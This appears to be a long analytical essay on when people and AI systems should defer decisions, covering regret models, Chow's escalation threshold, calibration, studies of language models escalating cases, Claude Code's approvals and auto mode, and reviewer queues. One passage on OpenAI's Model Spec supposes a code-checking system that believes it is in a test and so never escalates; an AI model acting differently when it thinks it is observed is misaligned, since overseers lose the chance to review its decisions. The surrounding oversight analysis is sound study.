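E[u(p) − K · (max u(q) − u(p))]

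where the maximum runs over the options q in A, and K measures how strongly she feels regret. The default, such as buying nothing, has a fixed value, and she doesn't expect to regret it. She takes the default if every option on the menu is worth less.

In their example, a shopper sees two unfamiliar jams, rose and hibiscus. She will like one (utility 5) and be lukewarm about the other (utility 1), but she doesn't know which is which. If the shop stocks only one of them, it is worth 3 to her on average, so she buys it. If the shop stocks both and K = 2, she has an even chance of picking the wrong one and feeling regret of 2 × (5 − 1) = 8. Her expected regret is 4, so each jam is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she buys neither. Adding an option can raise but never lower the regret attached to the others, so this model can also explain why people walk away from large selections. Buturak and Evren cite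 a field study in which a small tasting booth in a grocery store sold much more than a larger one.

The same formula works when the uncertainty is about the world instead of one's tastes. For the software update, the best act in hindsight brings 100 if the update is sound and 0 if it is faulty, which averages 80. Releasing brings 20 on average, which is 60 less, so it is worth 20 − 60K to a head who expects regret. Holding back is worth −80K. If K = 5/6, releasing is worth −30, and the head would give up as much as 30 to leave the matter to the status quo. Perfect tests were also worth 60 to her, because perfect information would remove the same losses she might regret.

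This head will pay as much to defer as one whose cost of deciding is 30, but if the release shrinks to a hundredth of its size, her regret shrinks with it. She will then still pay up to 0.30, while the head who lacks confidence will pay nothing. Regret also doesn't depend on how good the evidence is. If one head bases a probability of 0.8 on a thousand past updates and another bases it on a hunch, both expect the same regret. In Hill's theory, the thousand updates would make the first head confident enough to release.

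None of the headset or lottery experiments varied the evidence behind a given estimate, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The regret model also relies on people not expecting to regret the default, which is doubtful for important decisions. For example, a head who defers and loses a sale could blame herself for that too.

### Paying to keep a decision

People sometimes pay to decide for themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) gave each participant control of a risky project that she could hand over to a partner. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for her to hand it over, the level at which keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to her. Later, with no decision to make, she put a price on each of the two gambles, one from keeping control and one from handing it over at that minimum.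 Most participants valued the gamble under the partner's control more highly, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

This is consistent with the deferral experiments. People who put off choosing a headset or a lottery made the choice themselves later, so they gave up no control. Those who paid for Cettolin and Riedl's random device did give up control, but to a device rather than another person. These experiments therefore don't show that people will pay a colleague who knows no more than they do to decide for them.

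The value of control can be added to Hill's combined model as a further term, v:

VIₓ(A) + c(D(A)) − v

If the head of the software team values being in charge of the release at 10, she will pay 66 instead of 76 to hand it to the colleague with the tests, and 20 instead of 30 to hand it to someone who knows nothing. An observer who sees the 20 can't tell whether her cost of deciding is 20, or 30 less the 10 she gets from being in charge. The observer could find out by also asking what she would pay to postpone the decision and make it herself, having learned nothing in the meantime. She might pay 30 for that, if postponing brings the same relief.

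### Does deferral disappear when less is at stake?

Hill predicts that someone who defers only because she lacks confidence will stop paying once the decision is small enough, in violation of Deferral-Independence.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, in which 200 people imagined that their employer had offered them a retirement plan. They could join at once or wait while they looked for more information. When the decision affected 80% of their retirement income, 87% waited, compared with 69% when it affected 3%. People also expected the larger decision to be harder, rating its difficulty 72 out of 100 against 50 for the smaller one, although the plan was the same. These results fit the maxim that higher stakes call for more confidence, but people who care only about information could give the same answers, because information is worth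 more when more depends on it.

Another version, with 302 people, reduced that problem by letting them switch plans or leave at any time, so they could join at once and keep looking. Even so, 79% put off the larger decision and 65% the smaller one. Hill's rule can also explain why importance made no difference when one option was clearly better, since an option that is best under every probability remains best at any level of confidence.

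Most people still deferred, however, when only 3% of their income was involved. These decisions were imaginary, and mentioning the option to defer may have raised the deferral rates.

The lottery experiment includes a comparison that used real money, though Dohmen and Gerasimou designed it for another purpose. One menu had the harder pair of lotteries, with an average prize of 12. Another had the same pair with every chance of winning halved, as if a coin toss first decided whether the participant would play. This is a smaller version of the first menu in Hill's sense. People deferred on it 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the original, although the fee was twice as large relative to the average prize.

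If smaller decisions needed less confidence, one would expect the opposite. But halving the chances also made them harder to read, with figures such as 625 and 225 in a thousand, and Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that participants may not have thought the effort worthwhile for so little money. The participants knew all the odds, so the result doesn't count directly against Hill's theory either.

None of these experiments tests Hill's prediction, and there seems to be no published one that does. A proper test would offer a bet with unknown odds at several sizes, all equally easy to read. At each size, the experimenters would find the highest fee a person would pay to leave the choice to someone who knows nothing about the odds. A person who wants only information would never pay. As the bet shrinks, the highest fee should fall in proportion if the person fears regret, but reach zero while the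 bet is still worth something if she lacks confidence. The fee should be due every time she defers. If it averaged only half a penny, almost any reluctance to choose would look the same.

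## Setting the threshold at which an AI system hands a case to a person

A company that lets an AI system make routine decisions must choose which of them the system should hand to a human overseer. The choice again depends on how much the overseer's knowledge is worth. In the simplest case, the company sets a single threshold, and the system hands over any case where its probability of being right is below that threshold.

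Suppose the team head's company also uses an AI system to check small code changes. The system accepts or rejects each change, and a wrong decision costs the company 20, whether it lets in a bad change or keeps out a good one. An engineer can decide instead, which costs 5 in working time and delay. The company can set the threshold in four steps:

1. Estimate the cost of an error and the cost of a review.
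2. Measure the system's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities of being right and how often it really is right.
3. Calculate the threshold from the two costs and the overseer's own accuracy.
4. Test the threshold on past cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's decision is right, w the cost of an error and x the cost of a review. If the system acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it hands the case to an overseer who is always right, the cost is x. It should therefore hand over when

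(1 − p)w > x, or equivalently p < 1 − x/w.

Under Chow's rule, an AI system hands a case to a person when its probability of being correct is below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject an unclear one. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the system's probabilities are calibrated. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 50 and 200 also give 0.75. If an error costs 500 and a review still costs 5, the threshold rises to 0.99.

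Overseers also make mistakes. If the engineer is right with probability q, handing over costs x + (1 − q)w, and the system should do so when

(1 − p)w > x + (1 − q)w, or equivalently p < q − x/w.

For an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Her review is worth its price only when the system is at least 25 percentage points less likely to be right than she is. On a yes-or-no decision, a calibrated system can always choose an answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, because it can switch to the other answer if its first falls below that. So at these prices, an engineer who is right less than 75% of the time is never worth consulting.

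Both formulas assume that every error loses the same amount, which isn't true of the software update. Releasing a faulty update loses 300, while holding back a sound one forgoes a gain of 100. Suppose an AI system making that decision could pass it to a perfect tester for 30. If the system would otherwise release the update, its expected loss from error is 300(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the update is sound. This is more than 30 when p is below 0.9. If it would otherwise hold the update back, its expected loss is 100p, which is more than 30 when p is above 0.3. The system should therefore hand the decision to the tester when p is between 0.3 and 0.9.

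With the colleague who is right 90% of the time, the range narrows to between 0.5 and about 0.86. The head's estimate of 0.8 lies inside both ranges, as expected, since the two testers are worth 60 and 46 to her and cost only 30.

### Checking the stated probabilities

Suppose the company knows the right decision for 1,000 past code changes and groups the changes by the probability the system gave for each.

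| Stated probability of being right | Number of changes | Share actually right | Expected cost of acting, per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 93% | 1.4 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 80% | 4 |
| 0.78 | 200 | 70% | 6 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60% | 8 |

If the company applies the 0.75 threshold to the stated probabilities, the system acts on the first three groups and hands over the last. The total cost is 700 + 800 + 1,200 + 500 = 3,200. But the system is right only 70% of the time in the third group, so an engineer should have taken it. Applying the threshold to the actual shares instead lowers the total cost to 3,000. Acting on every change costs 3,500, and handing over every change costs 5,000.

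If the engineer is right 90% of the time, each handover costs 7 instead of 5. The system should then keep the third group, and the lowest total cost is 3,400. That saves only 100 compared with having no engineer, whereas a perfect engineer would save 500. The company should therefore measure the engineer's accuracy as carefully as the system's, using the kind of case it plans to hand over, because an engineer who is right 90% of the time overall may do worse on changes that are hard for everyone.

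DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show what happens if the system overstates its accuracy by a fixed amount. A system that adds 0.10 to every probability and uses a threshold of 0.75 acts whenever it is at least 65% likely to be right. At a true probability of 0.66, acting has an expected cost of 6.8, while a review costs 5. A system that understates its accuracy by 0.10 hands over every case where its true probability of being right is below 0.85. At 0.84, the company therefore pays 5 for a review when acting would have an expected cost of 3.2. If the company knows the error, it can adjust the threshold by the same amount, but this doesn't work if the system is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others.

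Good calibration is not enough either. A system that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every change and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but those scores don't help anyone decide which changes to hand over. It acts on all of them, at an average cost of 4. Suppose it is right on 95% of one half of the changes and 65% of the other. If it could tell the halves apart, it would act on the first and hand over the second, and the average cost would fall to 3.

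### Learning where the overseer does better

An overseer's accuracy also varies from case to case. In learning to defer, developers train a part of the system, called the rejector, to decide who takes each case. They train it on past cases, each with the correct answer and the person's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule for when review costs nothing, which is to hand over a case if the person is more likely than the system to get it right. When review has a cost, the rule is again p < q − x/w, with a separate q for each case.

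The cases that are hardest for a system are therefore not always the ones it should hand over. The table shows three code changes, with costs of 5 and 20 as before.

| Code change | System right | Engineer right | Threshold | Cost of acting | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In old code that nobody understands | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 9 | 13 |
| Affects a promise made to a customer | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
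| Routine | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1 | 5.6 |

The system is least sure about the first change, to the old code, but the engineer would do little better, so reviewing it would mostly waste her time. She should take the second change instead, because she knows what the company promised the customer. With a single threshold of 0.65, based on the engineer's average accuracy, the system would have handed over the first change and kept the second.

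Knowledge of this kind can also let a person outperform a system that makes the best possible use of its data. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years. A medical AI system may have been trained on millions of publications and records, but it can't match the doctor's knowledge of that patient.

This is a problem for the rejector, which doesn't have the doctor's knowledge either. Suppose the system is right on 65% of a group of changes, so that acting costs 7. On half of them the engineer knows something relevant and is right 99% of the time, and on the other half she is right 70% of the time. If the rejector can't tell the halves apart, it can use only her average accuracy of 84.5%. Handing over a change then costs 8.1, so the system keeps every change. If the rejector could pick out the first half, handing those over would cost 5.2 each,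 and the average cost across the group would fall from 7 to 6.1.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each party is better. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when she relies on information that the system can't observe. They remark that if delegation required complete knowledge of how everyone behaves, the delegating system could simply make the predictions itself. A company can sometimes give the rejector some information about what the overseer knows, for example by labeling every code change that affects a customer's contract.

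The overseer's accuracy may also depend on whether she sees the system's answer. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which better-calibrated confidence scores did not improve people's decisions. In one, people tended to do better when the scores exaggerated or understated the system's confidence. In the other, both calibrated and uncalibrated scores helped people. So the system needs calibrated probabilities to choose who decides, but they may not be the best scores to show the person afterwards. A company should measure q with the display its overseers will use.

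### Tests of eight language models

Many companies now give such decisions to large language models, which nobody has trained on the company's own costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight of these models hand a case to a person. They used records of real outcomes and human decisions for four tasks: predicting whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer will rate higher.

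Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, such as that lenders approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. The model first made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then received its own prediction and had to either implement it or escalate the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy given in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold.

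The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong in itself. But by Chow's rule, each threshold would be right if an error cost 1/(1 − threshold) times as much as a review.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio for which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
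| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line is still above one half at perfect accuracy. No cost of error would justify that if reviews cost anything. The thresholds are rough because several models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly as accuracy increased, which a straight line doesn't capture. Even so, the differences between models are large, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicts them. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same company, are 38 points apart.

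The study treats the overseer's answer as always correct. That makes sense for loan approvals and toxic comments, where the model has to match the recorded human judgement. It makes less sense for hotel bookings, since a manager can't be sure which guests will cancel. If she is right 80% of the time and an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold should be 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The thresholds of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, which seem too low next to those of the other models, would be about right for that job.

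DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They removed the hint, recorded the model's escalation rate, and found which accuracy stated in a hint had produced the same rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of a model and a condition (66%). Their implied accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. This measure assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, which may not be quite true.

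Averages hide some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averages 80%, close to its real 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one condition of the loan task and 27 points too high in one condition of the Wikipedia task. A model with higher implied accuracy is also not necessarily less inclined to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied accuracy, yet it was one of the two models most inclined to escalate.

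DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason more before answering. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
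| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted on its own too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, but combining the two changes produced large gains.

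Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used example answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then made the choice with the lower expected cost nearly every time, with cost ratios from 2 to 50, with the costs worded in different ways, and on the film task, which wasn't part of the training.

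Without the hint, however, the fine-tuned model was right only about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested. It followed the same steps but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where those figures lie at or just above the threshold, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught the model to calculate and apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own accuracy. In most real work there is no hint, and the company has to supply the accuracy figure from its own records.

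All eight models had fallen well behind the strongest ones by late 2026. Because even models from the same maker differed, a company can't infer a newer model's threshold from those of these eight and has to measure it. The method is easy to reuse because it needs only past cases with known answers.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

Usage data show how often an agent turns to a person, but not whether it asks at the right moments. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if Claude is less likely to be right on complex tasks. But Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping in the wrong places, and that product features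 such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

To judge the threshold, we would need to know how often Claude would have been right when it asked, and how often it was wrong when it didn't ask. The interruptions give limited evidence about how often it was wrong when it didn't ask. In 32% of them, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or to correct something. Claude probably should have asked first in some of these cases.

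At the time of the study, users had to approve every action unless they changed the settings, which amounts to a threshold of 1. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users are more likely to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That approach makes sense if most actions are right and most mistakes are easy to reverse.

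Asking about everything can also make the overseer less accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention. If fatigue lowers an overseer's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8, the threshold in the code-change example should fall from 0.65 to 0.55, because asking has become less useful. How many cases one person can handle well is part of the wider problem of queues.

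According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company has since changed the default on several subscription plans so that a separate classifier checks each action. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue by itself or asks the user.

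This arrangement selects actions mainly by how much an error would cost, and less by how likely one is. This shortcut is reasonable when the costs differ enormously. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, an agent should act without review only when it is at least 99% likely to be right, and few agents can be trusted to know when they are that reliable. Few actions seem to need this treatment. In a sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

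### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI uses words instead of numbers to guide when its models should ask questions. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This agrees with the value of information, because an answer that wouldn't change what the model does next has no value. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects.

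OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model, now called GPT in the Spec, should check with the user if it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, or if an opportunity has come up that she might want to take. Where necessary, it should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative.

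Another instruction in the new Spec tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Suppose the system that checks code changes instead estimates a 90% chance that it is in a test, and assigns no cost to errors in a test. The expected cost of an error then falls from 20 to 2. Under the threshold formula, the system would never hand over a case, however unsure it was, because a review costs 5.

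In one respect, the Spec departs from Chow's rule. It gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. If GPT were 95% sure of the regret, a rule that compared only probabilities and costs could allow it to withhold the email without asking. The Spec instead wants GPT to raise the point and not to treat its prediction as a decision that the user has already made. So the right to decide matters here as well as the chance of being right. (An AI system that is unsure what its overseer wants faces a further problem, since it may not know what counts as an error.)

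None of these instructions sets a probability, so a developer using an OpenAI model still has to measure the threshold it applies in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Two systems that both report 0.8

Chow's rule uses a single probability, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Suppose two systems each output a probability of 0.8 that their decision on a code change is right. Engineers have checked 1,000 of the first system's decisions with this probability and found 800 right, but they have checked only 60 of the second system's and found 48 right. If a review costs 5, a wrong decision costs 20, and the reviewing engineer is never wrong, both systems should act, since acting has an expected cost of 4.

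Even under Chow's rule, a very small sample can change whether a system should act. If engineers had checked five decisions and found four right, 0.8 would be a poor estimate of the system's accuracy. Someone who had considered every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely would now estimate 5/7, or about 0.71, which is below the threshold. The same method gives 0.79 for 48 right out of 60, so the second system should still act. Any reason to treat it differently from the first has to come from the uncertainty around the estimate.

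Hill's confidence ranking can represent that uncertainty, although applying it to an AI system goes beyond his theory, which is about people. Suppose the company requires the 95% confidence level for decisions of this size. The first system's set of probabilities then runs from about 0.775 to 0.825, and the second's from 0.70 to 0.90.

Hill's rule, unchanged, would have both systems act even if reviews were free. If a system has decided to accept a change, accepting is better than rejecting at any probability above one half, and both sets of probabilities lie well above that. The same fault made a confident team head turn down free tests. The remedy is to treat handing over as a third option and compare it with acting at every probability in the set.

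| | First system (1,000 decisions checked) | Second system (60 decisions checked) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Set at the 95% level | 0.775 to 0.825 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Expected cost of acting | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2 to 6 |
| Cost of a review | 5 | 5 |
| Unanimous choice | Act | None |

The second system needs a further rule. It acts if it goes by its best estimate, but hands the case over if it follows the worst-case rule, because acting might cost 6. The worst-case rule is easy to build in, since the system only has to compare the lowest value in its set, 0.70, with Chow's threshold of 0.75.

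A company could instead add Hill's cost of deciding to the cost of acting whenever there is no unanimous choice. Any amount above 1 would make the second system hand the case to a person, but the company would need a reason other than discomfort for the amount it chose. Under the worst-case rule, the company has to choose only the level of confidence.

The size of the decision also matters under the confidence rule, but not under Chow's. If an error costs 0.20 and a review 0.05, Chow's threshold is still 0.75, but the company might require only the 50% level of confidence for such small sums. The second system's set then runs from 0.77 to 0.83, entirely above the threshold, so the system can act alone. The engineer's accuracy matters under both rules. If the engineer is right only 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.65, and the second system can act alone even at the 95% level.

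If the second system really is right 80% of the time, each cautious handover costs 1 more than letting the system act. If its true accuracy is 70%, each handover saves 1. A company that only wants to minimise expected cost on a single change should accept the best estimate and let the system act. The case for caution is stronger if the same estimate governs thousands of changes, because an error in the estimate then affects all of them and doesn't average out.

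Sixty checks may also be less informative than they seem if the new cases differ from the old ones. GPT-5-mini's record on loans would have poorly predicted its confidence on Wikipedia comments. When a company moves a system to a new kind of task, it should widen the set, even if the system has a long record on the old task.

The extra handovers can be temporary. If the system records its own decision before passing a change on, the engineer's verdict adds to the evidence about the system's accuracy. If the system continues to be right 80% of the time, the lower end of the 95% set reaches 0.75 after about 250 checked decisions. That takes about 190 more reviews, at a total expected extra cost of about 190. After that, both systems act on the same cases.

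## Deferring over many decisions: queues, timing and mistakes that cannot be undone

The threshold of 0.75 for code changes assumes that a review always costs 5. That may be true while the engineer is free. If she already has changes waiting, another one delays her other reviews, so the cost of deferring one decision depends on how many the system has already deferred.

### A queue in front of the engineer

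Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to human experts. Those questions wait in a queue, and each one costs something for every period it waits. The full cost of a handover, M, is therefore the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting it causes, now and later. The system should hand over a question if its expected loss from answering is greater than M, which gives the threshold

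1 − M / (cost of an error).

This is Chow's rule with M in place of the cost of a review.

Suppose each waiting code change costs the company 1 an hour, and the engineer will next catch up with her queue in seven hours. An extra change makes the queue one longer for those seven hours, so it adds 7 to the review cost of 5. If an error costs 20, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

| Hours until the engineer catches up | Cost of a handover | Threshold if an error costs 20 | Threshold if an error costs 500 |
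|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.976 |

A calibrated system that only accepts or rejects changes stops deferring once the threshold falls to 0.5, because its confidence in its answer is always at least 50%. The threshold for very serious errors hardly changes, so as the queue grows, cases where an error would do little harm should drop out of it first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible or have a high impact.

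In the model, the system's accuracy is unknown at first, and the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. Suppose the experts happen to confirm the first four answers that it gave with a certain level of confidence. If the system takes its average so far at face value, it will estimate that such answers are always right and stop handing them over. Its true accuracy on them may be 60%, but without more reviews it can't correct the estimate.

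Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap by having the system use a cautious estimate, the lower end of an interval around its average so far. The interval is wide at first, so the system hands over more cases, and it narrows as the experts answer. This resembles the worst-case rule for the system with only 60 checked decisions, but here the system hands over extra cases in order to learn.

They tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen models. For each question, the model wrote 20 answers, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This measure was nearly useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time.

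The table shows each rule's total cost for that model over 100,000 questions, minus the cost of an ideal rule that uses the model's true accuracy at every level of confidence. One unit is the cost of one wrong answer.

| Rule | Competition mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate, counting the queue | 108 | 40 |
| Cautious estimate, ignoring the queue | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Average so far, counting the queue | 1,057 | 2,237 |
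| Confidence taken at face value, counting the queue | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue was the most damaging mistake here, but it mattered much less on school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time and seldom needed an expert. The effect also depended on how fast the experts worked. On the medical questions, when an expert had only a one in five chance of finishing a question in each round, the rules that ignored the queue did more than 200 times worse than the best rule that took it into account. When experts answered at once, taking the queue into account made no difference.

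In a separate simulation, Saketos and colleagues raised the chance of finishing a review in each round from 0.2 to 1. The average threshold rose from 0.27 to 0.875, the value Chow's rule gives without a queue, and the share of correct answers rose from 77% to 99%.

### Reviewers who fall behind or tire

The experts in these experiments were the answer keys of the datasets, so they were never wrong and never tired. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula to estimate how long cases wait for real reviewers. If cases arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer can handle μ an hour on average, the average wait is

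λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

If an engineer can review ten changes an hour and five arrive every hour, each change waits 6 minutes on average. If nine arrive, the average wait is 54 minutes, and at 9.5 it is nearly two hours. At ten, the queue grows without limit. A plan that keeps the engineer busy 95% of the time therefore leaves her unable to answer urgent requests quickly.

Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, and a one-off increase in capacity delays this only briefly. Suppose a company has 100 cases a day and can review 200. If the number of daily cases grows by 10% a month and daily capacity grows by 20 cases a month, the load overtakes capacity in month 19. Doubling the starting capacity to 400 delays this until month 23.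 To gain more time, the company has to slow the growth in cases that need review.

Overloaded reviewers also do worse work. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), a long queue makes people more selective about which AI outputs they check, because time spent on one output delays the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue and finds that escalating more often can make a system less safe.

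Suppose the system is right on 60% of the 100 difficult code changes that come in each day, an error costs 20 and a review costs 5. If an engineer reviews 20 of the changes, she is right 95% of the time, so each review saves 0.35 × 20 = 7 in errors. That is a net gain of 2 per review, or 40 a day. If she reviews all 100 and her accuracy falls to 80%, each review saves only 4, and the company loses 100 a day compared with having no reviews. These accuracies are invented, and the results in *Oversight Has a Capacity* also come from a model of fatigue, not from studies of people. A company would have to measure how fast its own reviewers tire.

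*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests doing this by slipping known errors into the stream of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds this limit, the company should slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

### Handing over partway through a task

The systems discussed so far decide whether to hand over a case when it arrives. An agent working on a long task can also start alone and hand over later. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model, the junior, that can pass a problem to a larger model, the senior, at any point while it writes its answer. Handing over therefore uses computing time instead of a person's attention, but the calculation has the same form.

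Let p be the junior's current probability that its finished answer will be right, q the senior's accuracy, w the cost of a wrong answer and x the cost of handing over. Each further step costs the junior k, and n steps remain. Finishing alone has an expected cost of nk + (1 − p)w, and handing over costs x + (1 − q)w. The junior should therefore hand over when

p < q − x/w + nk/w.

The first two terms are the threshold for a single case with a fallible overseer. The last term raises the threshold early in the task, when finishing alone would still take a lot of work. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer takes 40 steps, q = 0.9, w = 1, x = 0.15 and k = 0.002. After the first step, 39 remain and the threshold is 0.75 + 0.078 = 0.828. It falls to 0.75 by the end.

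The formula makes the junior hand over too early, because it compares handing over now only with never handing over. The junior could also continue for a few steps and hand over if the signs get worse. One more step costs only 0.002 and brings new evidence, so waiting is often worthwhile. Shaikh finds the best rule by working backwards from the last step and comparing, at each step, handing over immediately with continuing for one more step. The rule's threshold is only 0.02 early on and rises slowly to 0.08. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, it jumps to 0.75.

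| Rule | Share handed over | Right answers | Cost of computing | Total cost, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior does everything | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior does everything | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Formula above | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Best rule | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The table overstates how well the junior and senior perform together. In the simulation, the senior is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard problems, but a real senior would do worse on the problems the junior can't solve.

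Shaikh's test with real models shows this. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so even with a perfect rule for handing over, the two models could not have solved more than 83.3%. To get 75% of the tasks right, handing over partway still used 30.2% less computing than letting the smaller model finish and then passing on its least confident answers. At about that accuracy, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. The test used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how much the more elaborate rule would add.

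Neither rule helps when the junior is confident and wrong. Shaikh altered the simulation so that 30% of failing answers gave the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over 37% of cases instead of 47%.

### When waiting does harm

In Shaikh's model, an answer has no effect on the world until it is finished, so a late handover wastes some computation but the senior can still correct everything. An agent that edits files or sends messages may have already done damage by the time it hands over, or built a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

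*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. Researchers at PwC in the United States supplied missing information to agents at set points in long tasks, over more than 6,000 runs. Agents that received information about the goal early solved 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but those that received it after 10% of the work did hardly better than agents that never received it. Details of the input stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, every kind of clarification left agents worse off than if they had never asked.

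We can add this danger to Shaikh's calculation. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage that the senior can't repair, and that the damage is 18 times as bad as a wrong answer. This adds 0.018 to the cost of each step, raising it from 0.002 to 0.02. Shaikh also computed the best rule for that cost, and its threshold is close to 1 for the first half of the task, so the junior should now hand over almost immediately instead of waiting.

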